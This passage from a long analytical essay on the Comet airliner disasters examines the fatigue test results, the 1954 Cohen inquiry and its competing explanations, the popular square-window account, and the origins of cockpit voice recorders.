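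So the static tests also could not show which stress estimate was right, because a corner with a much higher peak stress than de Havilland had estimated could survive them by yielding. By de Havilland's estimate, the metal near the corner would reach its breaking strength at about 19 lb per square inch. The window panels held nearly 20, which must have looked like good confirmation.

### What the overload left behind

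Yielding kept the corner from breaking but changed how it would behave afterwards. The assessors described the process in general terms. As a numerical illustration, suppose the stress at the corner was 50,000 when the pressure reached 2P.

When de Havilland released the pressure, most of the skin returned to its original size. The metal at the corner could not, because it had stretched permanently and was now slightly too long for the space it had to fit. The surrounding skin squeezed it. Metal behaves like a spring again while it unloads, so the stress at the corner fell by the full 86,000:

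50,000 − 86,000 = −36,000

The minus sign means compression. Engineers call a stress that remains after the load has gone a residual stress. When the company next raised the cabin to working pressure, the stress at the corner rose by 43,000 from this new starting point:

−36,000 + 43,000 = 7,000

At the same corner of a new aircraft, the stress would go from zero to 43,000 and back on every flight. In the test section, it went from −36,000 to 7,000. Both ranges span 43,000, but the metal in the test section was in compression for most of the cycle. Compression tends to hold a crack shut, and a crack grows mainly when tension pulls it open.

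These figures are oversimplified. The metal may also have yielded a little in compression, and the cracks on the sister aircraft started at rivet holes rather than at the edge. The stress around the outer row of rivets was only about 20,000, but if a countersunk hole multiplied it by three, the metal beside the hole would also have yielded at 2P and ended up in compression. Later laboratory work supports the general idea. In *Cumulative fatigue damage studies of pinned-lug and clamped-lug structural elements*, Kirkby and Edwards (1969) showed how an earlier static load affected the fatigue of aluminium alloy parts, and attributed the patterns they found to residual stresses at the stress concentrations.

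The permanent stretch was too small to see. On the numbers above, it was about 0.36 per cent, or less than two thousandths of an inch over half an inch of metal. The test section looked undamaged, as de Havilland had hoped, but it no longer represented the aircraft the company was selling.

The tank aircraft had never been loaded beyond 1⅓P. After a load of that size, the same arithmetic gives a peak of about 36,000 at working pressure, compared with 43,000 in a new cabin and 7,000 in the test section. A proof test may therefore protect a cabin a little, but far less than a test to 2P.

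Lord Cohen's report gives two different counts of the overloads the section had received. Its history of the project lists about 30 applications of pressures between P and 2P, but a later passage lists two applications of 2P and nearly 20 between P and 2P. The explanation does not depend on which count is right, since one load to 2P would have produced most of the effect.

The FAA attributes the longer life to cold-working, a change in the metal when it is stretched beyond its elastic limit. Some cold-working probably happened, but a stretch of less than 1 per cent would not harden the alloy much. The assessors' explanation, that the distribution of stress changed, seems better.

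Engineers already understood this process and had sometimes used it deliberately to make parts last longer. Someone had suggested using it on pressure cabins, but the assessors saw "obvious difficulties, not to say dangers". If de Havilland had loaded every Comet to 2P before delivery, its fatigue test would at least have been a better guide to how long the fleet's cabins would last.

Hall suggested to the inquiry that the earlier overloads might explain why the section had lasted so long. Harper, of de Havilland, replied that he had been aware of this possibility. He had thought the margin large enough to cover it, because the section had lasted more than 22 times as long as the most heavily used Comet had flown by July 1953.

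### How else the specimens differed from a Comet

De Havilland had to close each open-ended test section of the cabin with a stiff bulkhead so that it would hold pressure. The bulkhead stopped the skin beside it from expanding freely, which altered the stresses there. On the front section, the bulkhead was rather close to the windows that most interested the inquiry. The assessors said this made conclusions about the aircraft less reliable, but they could not say whether it had made the section stronger or weaker than the same part of a complete cabin.

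Neither test section had its full set of windows. The company also tested small window panels, but mounted them on the face of a stiff steel box, whereas the skin around a real window is part of a flexible curved shell. The assessors could not tell how much either difference affected the results. Lord Cohen thought that even the static strength of a complete Comet cabin remained uncertain, and recommended a test to measure it.

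The choice of section for the fatigue test may also have mattered. On the sister aircraft, cracks appeared first and in the greatest numbers at the six windows over the wing, and all six had cracked by 8,941 cycles. Those windows were in the centre section, for which the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation describes static tests but no repeated loading.

De Havilland's 1953 test also used pressure alone, without the wing loads that the RAE applied in the tank. The sister aircraft is a useful comparison because the RAE tested it under pressure alone too, and according to the FAA no production Comet had ever been pressurised to 2P. One of its windows first came close to bursting at 6,042 cycles. The RAE repaired that window and others and continued the test. The left forward escape hatch, which had failed in the tank aircraft at about 3,060 cycles, did not fail until 11,246.

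| Cabin | Loads in the fatigue test | Earlier load to 2P | Cycles to failure in the front part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank aircraft | Pressure and wing loads | No | About 3,060 |
| Sister aircraft | Pressure only | No | 11,246 |
| De Havilland's front section | Pressure only | Yes | About 18,000 |

The table suggests that the overload may have mattered less than the FAA claims. The FAA attributes the section's long life "in large part" to cold-working. But de Havilland's section lasted only 1.6 times as long as the front of a Comet that was tested under pressure alone and had never been pressurised to 2P, and scatter could easily produce a difference of that size. The assessors more cautiously called the overload "at any rate a partial explanation". Each row has only one specimen, so nobody can say precisely how much of the section's long life was due to the overload.

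The errors also multiply. If including the missing wing loads would have halved the section's life, 18,000 becomes 9,000. If de Havilland's section was also at the strong end of a 9-to-1 range, the weakest cabin in the fleet would fail at about 1,000 flights. The Naples aircraft had made 900. This is a worst case, but it makes no allowance for the overload or the bulkhead. Harper's 22-fold margin was large enough to cover any one of these effects but probably too small to cover them all together.

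### What a proof test can promise

Both lost aircraft had passed a proof test at 11 lb per square inch, the Elba aircraft 60 days before it broke up and the Naples aircraft 52 days before. This does not mean anyone did the tests badly. The Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering failures, describes proof loading as beneficial for the safety of most pressure vessels. But how long a cabin stays strong enough after passing depends on the size of the largest crack that could have survived the test and how fast that crack grows.

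Both can be estimated for the Comet. The crack that burst the sister aircraft's forward hatch at working pressure was 2.75 inches long, so by the square-root rule the length that would burst it at 1⅓P is:

2.75 × (3/4)² = 1.55 inches

A cabin that passed the proof test could therefore still have a crack about 1.5 inches long, which would need to grow another 1.2 inches to burst the cabin in ordinary flight. At the growth rates the RAE measured in the tank aircraft, that would take roughly 100 to 300 flights. The Elba aircraft made about 165 flights after its proof test.

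The estimate is rough, because some cracks on the sister aircraft grew to more than 6 inches before they became critical, but it gives an idea of how long a proof test's assurance lasted. To rely on such tests, BOAC would have had to repeat them perhaps every hundred flights, and it would have needed a reason to suspect cracks. De Havilland's 18,000 test cycles seemed to show that there was no such reason. The rules later required a fatigue test of a complete cabin that had not already been through a strength test.

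## The public inquiry and the strength of its proof

Lord Cohen opened the public inquiry in London on 19 October 1954, six months after the Naples loss. He, de Havilland and BOAC all accepted the RAE's conclusion that fatigue in the pressure cabin had destroyed the Elba aircraft. Two witnesses disagreed. One blamed the adhesive in the cabin's joints, and the other thought it improbable that two such young aircraft had failed from fatigue. The second objection was serious. The wreckage largely resolves it for the Elba aircraft, but investigators had almost no wreckage from the Naples aircraft.

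### How the inquiry worked

Members of Parliament had wanted the inquiries to start earlier. In July the Attorney-General told them that opening the inquiries before the evidence was ready would be a mistake (Hansard, 1954). He was right, because the searchers did not recover the roof panel with the signs of fatigue until August.

Sir William Farren, Professor William Duncan and Air Commodore Allen Wheeler advised Cohen on the engineering as assessors. They signed his reports on both accidents, and he recorded that they had not disagreed with one another on any material point. The court sat for 22 days and heard 46 witnesses in person, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's printed lists. It also spent a day at Farnborough, where the RAE explained its work in front of the tank aircraft and the rebuilt wreckage.

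Sir Lionel Heald presented the case for the Crown. According to *Time*, he began with Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that metal fatigue will bring down an airliner. Sir Hartley Shawcross, a former Attorney-General, appeared for de Havilland. Counsel also represented BOAC, the ARB, the pilots' association, the estates of several of the dead, and the firms that made the adhesive and the cabin pressure controls.

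The Crown therefore argued for fatigue from the first day, and de Havilland, the company with most to lose, did not contest it. Its agreement is some evidence for fatigue, because its engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone and had every reason to look for mistakes in the argument. But fatigue of a kind that nobody had foreseen was also a fairly comfortable explanation for the maker. Under cross-examination by Shawcross, Hall agreed that the Comet was well designed and well made, and said that it needed only a thicker skin and some strengthening, according to The Press' *Return of Comets* (1954).

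The RAE had found no sign that the pressure controls had failed and overinflated the cabin, but Cohen asked de Havilland for further evidence. One of its designers explained the valves in court, and their maker, Normalair, supplied details of the essential parts. Cohen then ruled out excessive pressure as a probable cause.

### The RAE's five reasons

The RAE gave five reasons for its opinion, and they rest on different kinds of evidence:

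| Reason | Main evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A Comet cabin of the Elba aircraft's age was at definite risk of fatigue failure | Tank test | The test covered one cabin, which lasted more than twice as long |
| The cabin was the first part to fail | Wreckage | Excessive pressure or a bomb could also have burst the cabin first |
| It failed in the same basic way as the tank aircraft | Wreckage compared with the tank test | The two cabins failed at different openings |
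| Fatigue was consistent with all the circumstantial evidence | Injuries, weather and the history of the flight | Some other explanations were consistent with much of it too |
| The Comet's other known defects had not caused the loss | Elimination, using the wreckage | An unknown defect would not be on the list |

The argument depends on the comparison between the wreckage and the tank aircraft. The wreckage showed signs of fatigue at the bolt hole, the same sort of place where the tank aircraft had split. Without those signs, a sceptic could accept that Comet cabins were prone to fatigue and that this one had burst first, and still suspect a bomb.

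The tank test also made those signs of fatigue easier to believe. If the tank aircraft had survived 30,000 flights, metallurgists might reasonably have wondered whether they were misinterpreting the marks in the metal.

The argument by elimination was weaker on its own, and it resembled the method the Abell Committee had used without success. The RAE listed three other defects: the wing's low resistance to fatigue, fuel entering the rear of the wing from the tank vents, and possible damage to the outer tanks during refuelling. Unlike the committee, the RAE could check each one against recovered wreckage that made up about 70 per cent of the aircraft, and it also had positive evidence for the remaining cause.

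### Jablonsky and the adhesive

Bruno Jablonsky made propeller blades from compressed wood and knew a good deal about glue. He distrusted Redux, the adhesive that attached the Comet's lengthwise stringers to its skin. There were about forty stringers around the cabin, some of them unbroken for 25 ft.

Jablonsky argued that temperature differences could break the glue between the cabin's skin and its stringers. The skin might be at 80°C on the ground in the tropics and far below freezing half an hour later at 40,000 ft. The stringers were inside the skin and would cool more slowly, so he thought the two might differ by 60 or 70°C. The skin would contract along the length of the cabin while the stringers held it back, putting a sideways, or shear, load on the glue. The glue might fail at once or after many flights. Jablonsky had also examined the wreckage at Farnborough and believed he could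 see where the glue had failed.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Aluminium alloy shrinks by about 23 millionths of its length for each degree that it cools. Over a 25 ft stringer, or 300 in, a difference of 65°C gives a mismatch of:

300 × 0.000023 × 65 = 0.45 in

That is a lot for glue to resist. But on the test flights of G-ANAV, the RAE measured the temperature of the skin and stringers at cruising height and concluded that the steady difference was unlikely to exceed about 10°C. This would reduce the mismatch to about 0.07 in and the load on the glue in the same proportion. The assessors thought the joints could easily carry that load.

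Jablonsky replied that measurements in steady flight could not show what happened during a fast climb. Cohen agreed that this objection had some merit, and based his decision on other evidence. De Havilland had used Redux widely in the Hornet and the Dove, and nobody produced an example of it failing in either aircraft. The company had also repeatedly heated and cooled typical joints between 60°C and −50°C without any appreciable loss of strength. The tank aircraft's service with BOAC had included all the climbs that worried Jablonsky, and inspectors found nothing wrong with its glue before or after the test.

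The broken glued joints in the wreckage still had to be explained. Most of the damage was near the open end of the rear fuselage, where the impact with the sea had also broken rivets and other fastenings. Ripley, who had examined the exposed glue at length, found no weakness in it.

Cohen rejected the theory without hesitation, and the direction of the split also counts against it. The split ran lengthwise, so hoop stress had opened it, and stringers do little to resist hoop stress. Weak glue might have made a burst worse, but it does not explain the fatigue at the bolt hole.

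### Tye and the two early failures

Walter Tye, the ARB's chief technical officer, accepted that the cabin had burst first but was not satisfied that fatigue was the cause. The aircraft tested in the tank had failed at about 3,000 flights, and if that was a fair average for a Comet, two failures at around 1,000 flights looked improbable.

The court did not put a number on this, but it is possible to do so with some assumptions. Fatigue lives often roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the life follows a bell curve. A cabin is then as likely to last less than a third of the median life as more than three times it. The inquiry heard that lives varied by at least 9 to 1. Suppose that this range covers four standard deviations, or about 95 per cent of all cabins. One standard deviation, in natural logarithms, is then:

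ln 9 / 4 = 0.55

Walker's correction for the loads missing from the tank gave the test cabin a life of 2,500 flights. If that was also the median, the Elba aircraft at 1,290 flights was this many standard deviations from it:

ln(1,290 / 2,500) / 0.55 = −1.2

About 11 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point. The table repeats the calculation for other medians. Its last column covers the whole fleet, because nobody chose these two aircraft in advance. Comets had flown nearly 25,000 hours, roughly the time nine aircraft would take to make 1,000 flights each.

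| Assumed median life | Chance of failure by 1,290 flights | Chance of failure by 900 flights | Chance of at least two failures among nine cabins by 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 flights | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| 2,500 flights | 11% | 3% | 7% |
| 1,500 flights | 39% | 18% | 65% |

Tye was therefore right to be puzzled, given his assumption, but the assumption is weak because one test cannot establish the median. If a single cabin lasts 2,500 flights and two standard deviations are a factor of three, the median could plausibly be anything from about 830 to 7,500 flights. A median of 1,500 would make the tank aircraft stronger than most, but not extraordinarily so.

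Walker preferred to take the three failures together. The longest life was just over three times the shortest, well inside the 9-to-1 range, so he did not find the pattern surprising. The average life, calculated with logarithms, is about 1,430 flights. But this approach treats both crashes as fatigue failures, which Tye doubted, and uses only the cabins that failed.

Including the Comets that kept flying would raise the estimate again. The size of the increase depends on how many flights each had made, but the inquiry's report gives that number for only one of them, the tank aircraft, which had made 1,230 flights in service. Its later failure in the tank is better evidence of its life than that number. To illustrate the effect of survivors, a cabin has about a 91 per cent chance of reaching 1,200 flights if the median life is 2,500 flights, and about 66 per cent if it is 1,500. Five cabins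 all reaching 1,200 flights would be about five times as likely if the median were 2,500.

The RAE's later test of the sister aircraft also partly supports Tye. That cabin first came close to bursting after 6,042 cycles. Halving that number to allow for the missing wing loads still gives about 3,000, twice 1,500. A median between 1,500 and 3,000 seems most likely, which would make the two early failures unlucky but not extraordinary.

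The chances also depend on the assumption that the 9 to 1 range spans four standard deviations. If it spans six, the chances for a median of 2,500 fall from 11 and 3 per cent to about 4 and 0.3 per cent. They rise if the true range is wider than 9 to 1, as the words "at least" allow.

The ARB's counsel asked Walker whether the tank test alone would have led him to expect a fatigue failure at 2,700 hours, about the age of the Naples aircraft. According to *Comet Inquiry*, Walker replied that the RAE would probably not have agreed to the aircraft continuing to fly, but this did not address whether he would have expected it to fail. A 3 per cent chance that a cabin will burst within 900 flights is too high for an airliner, but low enough to make someone look for another explanation after a crash. When counsel for the pilots asked for the maximum safe life of a Comet fuselage, Walker said he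 would not have thought it "worth flying at all".

Tye found no evidence of excessive cabin pressure, or of violent loads from gusts or the controls, and he could not name a possible cause that the RAE had overlooked. He told Heald that the tank test showed fatigue to be possible, and that it would become the most probable cause if investigators were completely confident that they had eliminated everything else. Cohen adopted this standard and found that the RAE had met it.

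Complete confidence in any list of causes is hard to justify, and Cohen did not really need it. An early fatigue failure may have been unlikely beforehand, but so was every other way for a Comet to break up in good weather. The wreckage contained signs of fatigue near the probable start of the fracture, and no evidence for the alternatives. For the Elba aircraft, this evidence outweighs odds of 11 or even 6 per cent.

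### The verdicts

Cohen signed his reports on 1 February 1955, and the Government published them on 12 February, according to Hansard's *Comet Aircraft Inquiry Report*. He found that the Elba aircraft had crashed because its pressure cabin failed from fatigue. He could give "no positive answer" for the Naples aircraft, but thought it at least possible that the cause was the same, because the weather, height and time since take-off had been similar. The few bodies recovered were also consistent with a burst cabin.

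Without wreckage from the Naples accident, Cohen could not rule out some of the Comet's other defects as causes. The RAE thought the wing's low resistance to fatigue might have contributed, though it had reasons to think this unlikely. Inspectors in London had also made a maintenance error, refitting a panel near the wheel well without tightening it properly. When the aircraft was in Rome, engineers found bolts lying loose inside the left wing. They secured the panel and saw no distortion, and Cohen was satisfied that the error had not contributed to the accident.

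The FAA later called cabin fatigue the most likely cause at Naples, which is stronger than the court's finding but seems reasonable. Fatigue explains the timing of both accidents well, since a cracked cabin is most likely to burst when the pressure difference nears its maximum, towards the top of the climb. The Elba finding also makes failure at the Naples aircraft's age more plausible. If one cabin failed at 1,290 flights and another at the equivalent of 2,500, a rough estimate of the median life is 1,800 flights, and the estimated chance of failure by 900 rises from 3 per cent to about 10. Accounting for the Comets that survived would lower that chance a little. The evidence for Naples is still much weaker than the proof for Elba, and Cohen was right to keep the two verdicts separate.

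### Responsibility

Cohen found that nobody's negligence caused the Elba accident, and he found no evidence of negligence in the Naples accident. He thought that de Havilland's calculations and its confidence in the test to 2P and the repeated-loading test of 1953 were reasonable given what engineers then knew. In the report on Naples he also cleared those who had let the Comet return to service, because they had followed normal practice.

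*The Comet Inquiry* (2025), a blog post on aviation history, argues that people would have lost their jobs if the inquiry had been fearless. Its best evidence is a joint statement from the parties, read to the court in the fifth week. They agreed that neither de Havilland's nor Hall's stress calculations contained mathematical errors, that the stress had been high enough to cause the failure, and that its exact value and location were irrelevant to the inquiry. The post suggests that this sounds like an agreement not to sue one another.

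The post gets some facts wrong (it gives the Elba aircraft 1,200 flying hours instead of 3,681), and its suggestion about motive is a guess. But the statement did end an awkward argument for de Havilland, and the court was unlikely to find negligence because Cohen judged the company by the standards of its profession. The ARB, which set many of those standards, had made the same mistake as the company. This was a fair way to judge negligence, but it left open whether the profession should have known better, since a general belief in the 2P test was not evidence that the test worked.

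Cohen found some lapses but thought none had contributed to a crash. The Elba aircraft's flight engineer had let his licence expire a month earlier. De Havilland's records also did not account for another drilled crack, at the right front corner of the rear ADF window.

### Murphy and the cause that mattered

Alfred Murphy, professor of industrial metallurgy at the University of Birmingham, thought it hardly mattered whether the Elba fracture had begun at the bolt hole or at the drilled crack on the opposite corner of the window. The stress around the corners was so high that several places were close to failing, and he saw no need to pursue "the last final speck" that had started the failure.

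Murphy reasoned from what would have prevented the accident. If de Havilland had left out that bolt hole, the cabin would still have had dozens of other holes in highly stressed metal, and one of them would probably have cracked before long. Lower general stress would have let the cabin tolerate the small imperfections that every factory produces. With high stress, Murphy said, the builder has to guard against "most minute variations from the ideal".

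The failures of the other cabins support his view. The tank aircraft failed from a rivet hole at an escape hatch, and de Havilland's test section failed from a small defect at a window corner. The sister aircraft cracked at one window after another. The flaws differed, but each was at the corner of an opening. Cohen largely agreed. He named the level of stress around the openings as the fundamental cause, and treated the bolt hole and the drilled crack as local influences that had raised it further.

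Withey's fifth-power law gives an idea of how much lower the stress needed to be. To extend a life of 900 flights to the 10,000 that de Havilland wanted, the stress would have to fall to this fraction of its original value:

(900 / 10,000)^(1/5) = 0.62

That is a cut of roughly 38 per cent. A change of around that size requires thicker skin and redesigned openings, because better drilling would not achieve it.

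Murphy's answer is the right one for anyone redesigning the Comet, but it does not answer Tye's question. High stress explains why the whole fleet had short lives, but not why the Elba aircraft failed at 1,290 flights when the tank aircraft lasted more than twice as long. Some of that difference probably came from the kind of small flaw that Murphy thought unnecessary to pursue. But investigators could not always tell which flaws had been dangerous, even when they had the metal to examine. The crack missing from de Havilland's records had grown past one of its drilled holes while the aircraft was in service, yet the cabin broke elsewhere.

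## Whether square windows caused the crashes

The corners of the openings in the Comet's cabin raised the stress, which was the main reason the cabins had short lives. But the windows were rectangles with well-rounded corners, not the sharp-cornered squares of the popular account, in which fatigue cracks spread from the window corners until the cabin burst. The Elba aircraft broke at an opening in its roof, not at a passenger window.

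Universities still teach versions of the square-window story. UNSW, an Australian university, attributes the cracks to "sharp corners around the plane's window openings". UNC Charlotte contrasts the Comet with today's aircraft, which it says have round or oval windows. The FAA's account is more careful, calling the windows "squarish" and correctly placing the first fracture at an ADF window on the Elba aircraft and at an escape hatch on the tank aircraft.

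Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, lists the square cabin window among common misconceptions about the Comet and suggests that the oval windows of later Comets may have encouraged it. The wording of the official report probably contributed too. The court called the openings over the aerials "windows", whereas Atkinson and colleagues and the Science Museum call them hatches. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation also wrote in its main text that the tank aircraft had failed at the corner of a cabin window, and identified the opening as an escape hatch only in the photograph captions. Anyone who read the text alone could reasonably conclude that passenger windows had failed in both aircraft.

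### The shape of the windows and where the cabins failed

The passenger windows were squarish, but their corners were not sharp. Each window was 16.6 in wide and 14 in high, with a corner radius of 3 in, so the curved corners took up 6 in of each side, or 36 per cent of the width and 43 per cent of the height.

The first serious failure began at a different kind of opening in each of the three Comets for which investigators could find the starting point:

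| Cabin | Opening | Where the crack began | Pressure cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elba aircraft | ADF window in the roof | Probably a countersunk bolt hole | 1,290 |
| Naples aircraft | Unknown | Unknown | 900 |
| Tank aircraft | Forward escape hatch | Rivet hole near a corner | About 3,060 |
| Sister aircraft | Passenger window | Countersunk rivet hole near a corner | 6,042, when it was close to bursting |
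| De Havilland's front section | Passenger window | Small defect in the skin at a corner | About 18,000 |

Passenger windows failed first only in the sister aircraft and de Havilland's section, both on the ground. Even with better passenger windows throughout, the Elba aircraft's roof could still have split on the same flight. But the passenger windows were also unsafe. Several had cracked on the tank aircraft before its hatch gave way, and a passenger window might have destroyed the Elba aircraft later if the roof had held.

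Besides its corners, each forward escape hatch had another weakness: it interrupted one of the cabin's hoop-shaped frames, so the builders put shorter partial frames beside it. The ordinary windows fitted between the frames. This difference may be why a crack at a hatch burst the sister aircraft's cabin at less than half the length that some cracks at passenger windows reached.

"Square windows" is therefore a poor summary of the failures. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2015), in a review of milestones in aircraft structures, describe them as two disintegrations of the pressure cabin caused by fatigue. This description is more accurate about the openings, but it attributes both losses to fatigue, and the court left the cause of the Naples loss undecided.

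### How much difference a rounder window would have made

The FAA says that stress flows freely around the curved edges of a modern window "with minimal build up". This is too optimistic, since even a round hole in a pressurised tube raises the stress at its edge to 2.5 times the hoop stress. The proportions of the opening matter as well. For an oval hole in a thin sheet under the same loads as the cabin skin, the standard result is:

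peak stress = hoop stress × (0.5 + 2 × width / height)

The width here runs along the cabin and the height runs round it. The formula works for ovals up to twice as high as they are wide, and gives these values:

| Shape of opening | Peak stress as a multiple of hoop stress |
|---|---|
| Oval 16.6 in wide and 14 in high | 2.9 |
| Circle | 2.5 |
| The same oval turned on end | 2.2 |
| Oval twice as high as it is wide | 1.5 |

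In a pressure cabin, the hoop stress is twice the lengthwise stress. An upright oval window suits this because its narrow dimension lies across the larger stress. The Comet's windows were wider than they were high, which was less favourable, so rounding them into ovals of the same proportions would have left much of the problem unsolved.

The RAE measured the stress at the edge of the third cabin window on three Comets. It averaged about 43,000 lb per square inch, or 3.1 times the hoop stress in plain skin of that thickness. The stress at the edge of a round hole would be 2.5 times the hoop stress, about 18 per cent lower than the measured average. Under Withey's law, fatigue life is inversely proportional to the fifth power of stress, so a round window would last roughly 2.7 times as long. De Havilland wanted 10,000 flights, nearly eight times as many as the Elba aircraft made, so circular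 windows alone would probably not have been enough to reach that target.

These figures are only a guide, because the formula describes a bare hole in a flat sheet, while a real window has a stiff frame, a pane pushing outwards and a curved skin around it. The real windows provide some evidence that the corner radius mattered. Atkinson and colleagues found about 20 per cent more stress at the corners of the passenger windows, which had a radius of 3 in, than at those of the escape hatches, which had a radius of 4 in. The hatches also differed in size and in their surrounding structure, so the radius may not account for the whole difference.

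### What the sister aircraft showed about corners and holes

The sister aircraft, G-ALYR, provides the best evidence of how the corners and the holes near them acted together. It had made 747 pressurised flights before the RAE put it in a tank and raised the cabin to working pressure about once every 65 seconds. The researchers watched the growing cracks through an inverted periscope and repaired each opening when its crack seemed about to spread suddenly. Four cracks spread out of control before the researchers stopped the test, some tearing the skin for 12 ft or more.

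By the end of the test, at 11,319 cycles, the researchers had found cracks at 16 corners of nine windows and two escape hatches. All the cracks had started at rivet holes rather than at the edge of the opening, where the opening's shape raises the stress most.

A countersunk hole adds its own stress concentration. If it triples the stress of 20,000 lb per square inch around the outer rivets, the stress beside the hole would be about 60,000, more than the RAE found at the edge of any window, although the metal would yield slightly before reaching that figure. The rivets may also have rubbed against the skin, which helps cracks start.

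The corners still mattered. The hoop-stress formula gives 14,100 psi for plain skin of the same thickness, so the corner raised the stress around the outer rivets by about 42 per cent. Under the fifth-power law, a hole there would last about a sixth as long as an identical hole in plain skin. This fits the test results well, because the cabin also had fastener holes along its frames, but the cracks started near the corners of openings.

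The surrounding structure also affected how cracks grew. Over the wing, de Havilland had riveted the skin to the frames beside the windows. A crack that ran into one of those rivet holes stopped for a while, in one case for more than 1,800 cycles. The hole blunted the crack's tip, as did the holes that workers drilled at the ends of small cracks. Where bolts held the skin to the frames only through the stringers, the frames did not slow the cracks.

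### Why the Elba aircraft broke at the roof

The test makes the location of the Elba fracture harder to explain. Atkinson and colleagues found no fatigue cracks at the sister aircraft's ADF windows, even after they removed the reinforcing plates to examine the skin underneath. That cabin had been through nearly nine times as many pressure cycles as the Elba aircraft's.

The stress measurements suggest that the ADF windows should have lasted longer than the passenger windows. On the same three Comets, the estimated stress at the edge of an ADF window was between 32,200 and 34,400, on average 22 per cent lower than at the third cabin window. By the fifth-power law, that would make its life about 3.5 times as long. The comparison is not exact, because the gauges were on the reinforcing plate and the Elba investigators found fatigue in the skin beneath it.

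Flight loads may account for part of the difference. In the air, the wing holds up the middle of the fuselage while the weight of the nose and tail pulls the ends down, which stretches the roof. A test under pressure alone omits this stretching. But the sister aircraft went through 11,319 cycles with no crack at the ADF windows. Halving that number to allow for the missing loads still gives about 5,660 cycles, or 4.4 times the life of the Elba aircraft.

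A ratio of 4.4 is within the 9 to 1 range of fatigue lives that the inquiry heard about, so the Elba aircraft need not have had anything unusual wrong with it. But small flaws are one cause of that range. Withey studied the Comet failures in *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I* (1997) and in a later talk that used modern analysis to examine common beliefs about the cause. His fifth-power law gives a rough idea of how large a flaw would have been needed.

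Under that law, growth in each cycle is proportional to stress⁵ × length^2.5. Adding up the cycles from a very short crack to a long one gives:

life ∝ 1 / (stress⁵ × starting length^1.5)

At the same stress, a crack that starts 2.7 times as long therefore has a life 4.4 times shorter. If the sister aircraft had a flaw a thousandth of an inch long at its ADF windows, a flaw of less than three thousandths in the other aircraft would explain the difference in their lives. The law is unreliable for cracks that small and ignores the time they take to form, but the calculation shows how a flaw too small for any inspector to see could have mattered.

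### How the holes were made

Another explanation is that the fault lay in how the factory made the holes. In one version, de Havilland meant to glue the window frames in place, but the builders riveted them instead. In another, they punched the rivet holes when they should have drilled them. Punching shears the metal and can leave a rough edge with tiny cracks, so fatigue could plausibly begin there.

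The first version is wrong that the builders left out the glue on the sister aircraft. Atkinson and colleagues describe window frames that de Havilland had glued to the skin with Redux and also riveted at the corners. A fairer criticism is that the riveting added holes where the stress was already high.

The story about punched holes does not come from the court. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation describes the probable starting point of the Elba fracture as a countersunk hole for a bolt, not a rivet, and does not mention punching. Countersinking means cutting or pressing a conical recess so that the bolt's head lies flush with the skin. Workers can countersink either drilled or punched holes, so the court's description does not rule out punching, but it provides no evidence for it.

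The court heard that metal around the ADF windows had cracked in the factory. Workers building the Elba aircraft found three cracks in the reinforcing plates, including the drilled one at the corner opposite the bolt hole. Harry Povey, de Havilland's production director, said that the company classed such cracks as major defects, so both the chief inspector and the design department had to approve the repair. Witnesses also mentioned cracks in the tank aircraft and the Naples aircraft. Lord Cohen's advisers told him that most aircraft developed some cracks and that requiring a crack-free skin would hardly be practicable.

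The story about punching may come from the manufacturing cracks and the RAE's suspicion that the same processes had left smaller ones. These make a flaw at the bolt hole more plausible, but nobody identified one there. The sister aircraft provides slight evidence that the quality of a hole could matter. Its first crack outside the section over the wing appeared at 6,901 cycles, at an oversized rivet hole, and no other opening outside that section cracked before 8,564 cycles. But this was a single hole, and it still lasted more than five times as long as the Elba aircraft.

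### What changed on the later Comets

De Havilland planned to address both the stress and the flaws when it redesigned the Comet. It promised the court that it would use thicker metal in the pressure cabin and strengthen and redesign the windows and other cut-outs. It aimed to lower the general stress enough that rivet holes, bolt holes and accidental cracks would no longer be dangerous. It also said it would approve a crack repair only if the repaired part would be as strong, and last as long, as if it had never cracked.

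Using both thicker skin and better openings saved weight. Based on the Naples aircraft's 900 flights, the stress had to fall by an estimated 38 per cent or so. Thickness alone would achieve this only if the skin beside the windows went from 0.036 in to about 0.058 in. If round windows provided the 18 per cent reduction calculated above, about 0.048 in would be enough. These figures are illustrations, not the dimensions de Havilland chose, but they show why a designer would want to change the shape even though it was only part of the problem.

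The later Comets had oval windows, and the redesign appears to have worked. According to Aerossurance, the Comet 4 entered service in October 1958, and the 77 aircraft of that series flew 1.7 million hours. They averaged about 22,000 hours each, six times as long as the Elba aircraft flew. Because de Havilland changed the skin and the openings together, this record cannot show how much of the improvement came from the shape of the windows.

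## The Comet losses and the origin of flight recorders

In April 1954 David Warren, an Australian chemist who had been thinking about the Comet accidents, proposed that airliners carry a device to record voices in the cockpit. Instruments that recorded an aircraft's height and speed already existed, and American regulators had been trying to make them compulsory since the 1940s. The Comet accidents were therefore only partly responsible for the flight recorder, though popular accounts often give them full credit. A recorder on the Elba aircraft would have ruled out several suspected causes, but it probably could not have shown whether a fatigue crack or a bomb had burst the cabin.

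### Warren's proposal

Warren specialised in aircraft fuels at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories, a government establishment in Melbourne. *The ARL 'Black Box' Flight Recorder* (Sear, 2001) traces his idea for a cockpit recorder to a meeting about the Comet, which Australia's Department of Civil Aviation called soon after the Calcutta crash in 1953. Fifty or sixty experts were invited, and Warren was there to discuss whether a fuel tank could have exploded. As the others talked, he thought of the Minifon, a pocket dictating machine he had seen at a trade fair, which recorded sound on magnetised steel wire. If one had been in the cockpit, investigators could have recovered the wire from the wreckage and played it back.

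The minutes of the meeting no longer exist, so this account depends on Warren's memory almost fifty years later. Some of it is probably mixed up with later events. Warren recalled someone suggesting that a hijacker had wanted to go to Cuba, which fits the 1960s much better than 1953. In Sear's account, specialists at the meeting also suggested that the cabin might have burst at its weakest point, but Lord Cohen found that nobody had suspected cabin fatigue in 1953.

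Warren's memorandum of April 1954 is firmer evidence. He argued that in almost every accident the pilot notices something wrong, from the instruments, the feel of the controls or what he can see. The pilot usually says something to the other pilot, but often has no time to use the radio. A recording of those few seconds would give investigators a clue to the cause. A fire would produce a shout and then instructions, and a careless landing would produce criticism from the co-pilot. If a fuel tank exploded, investigators would hear ordinary conversation, the start of a bang and then nothing.

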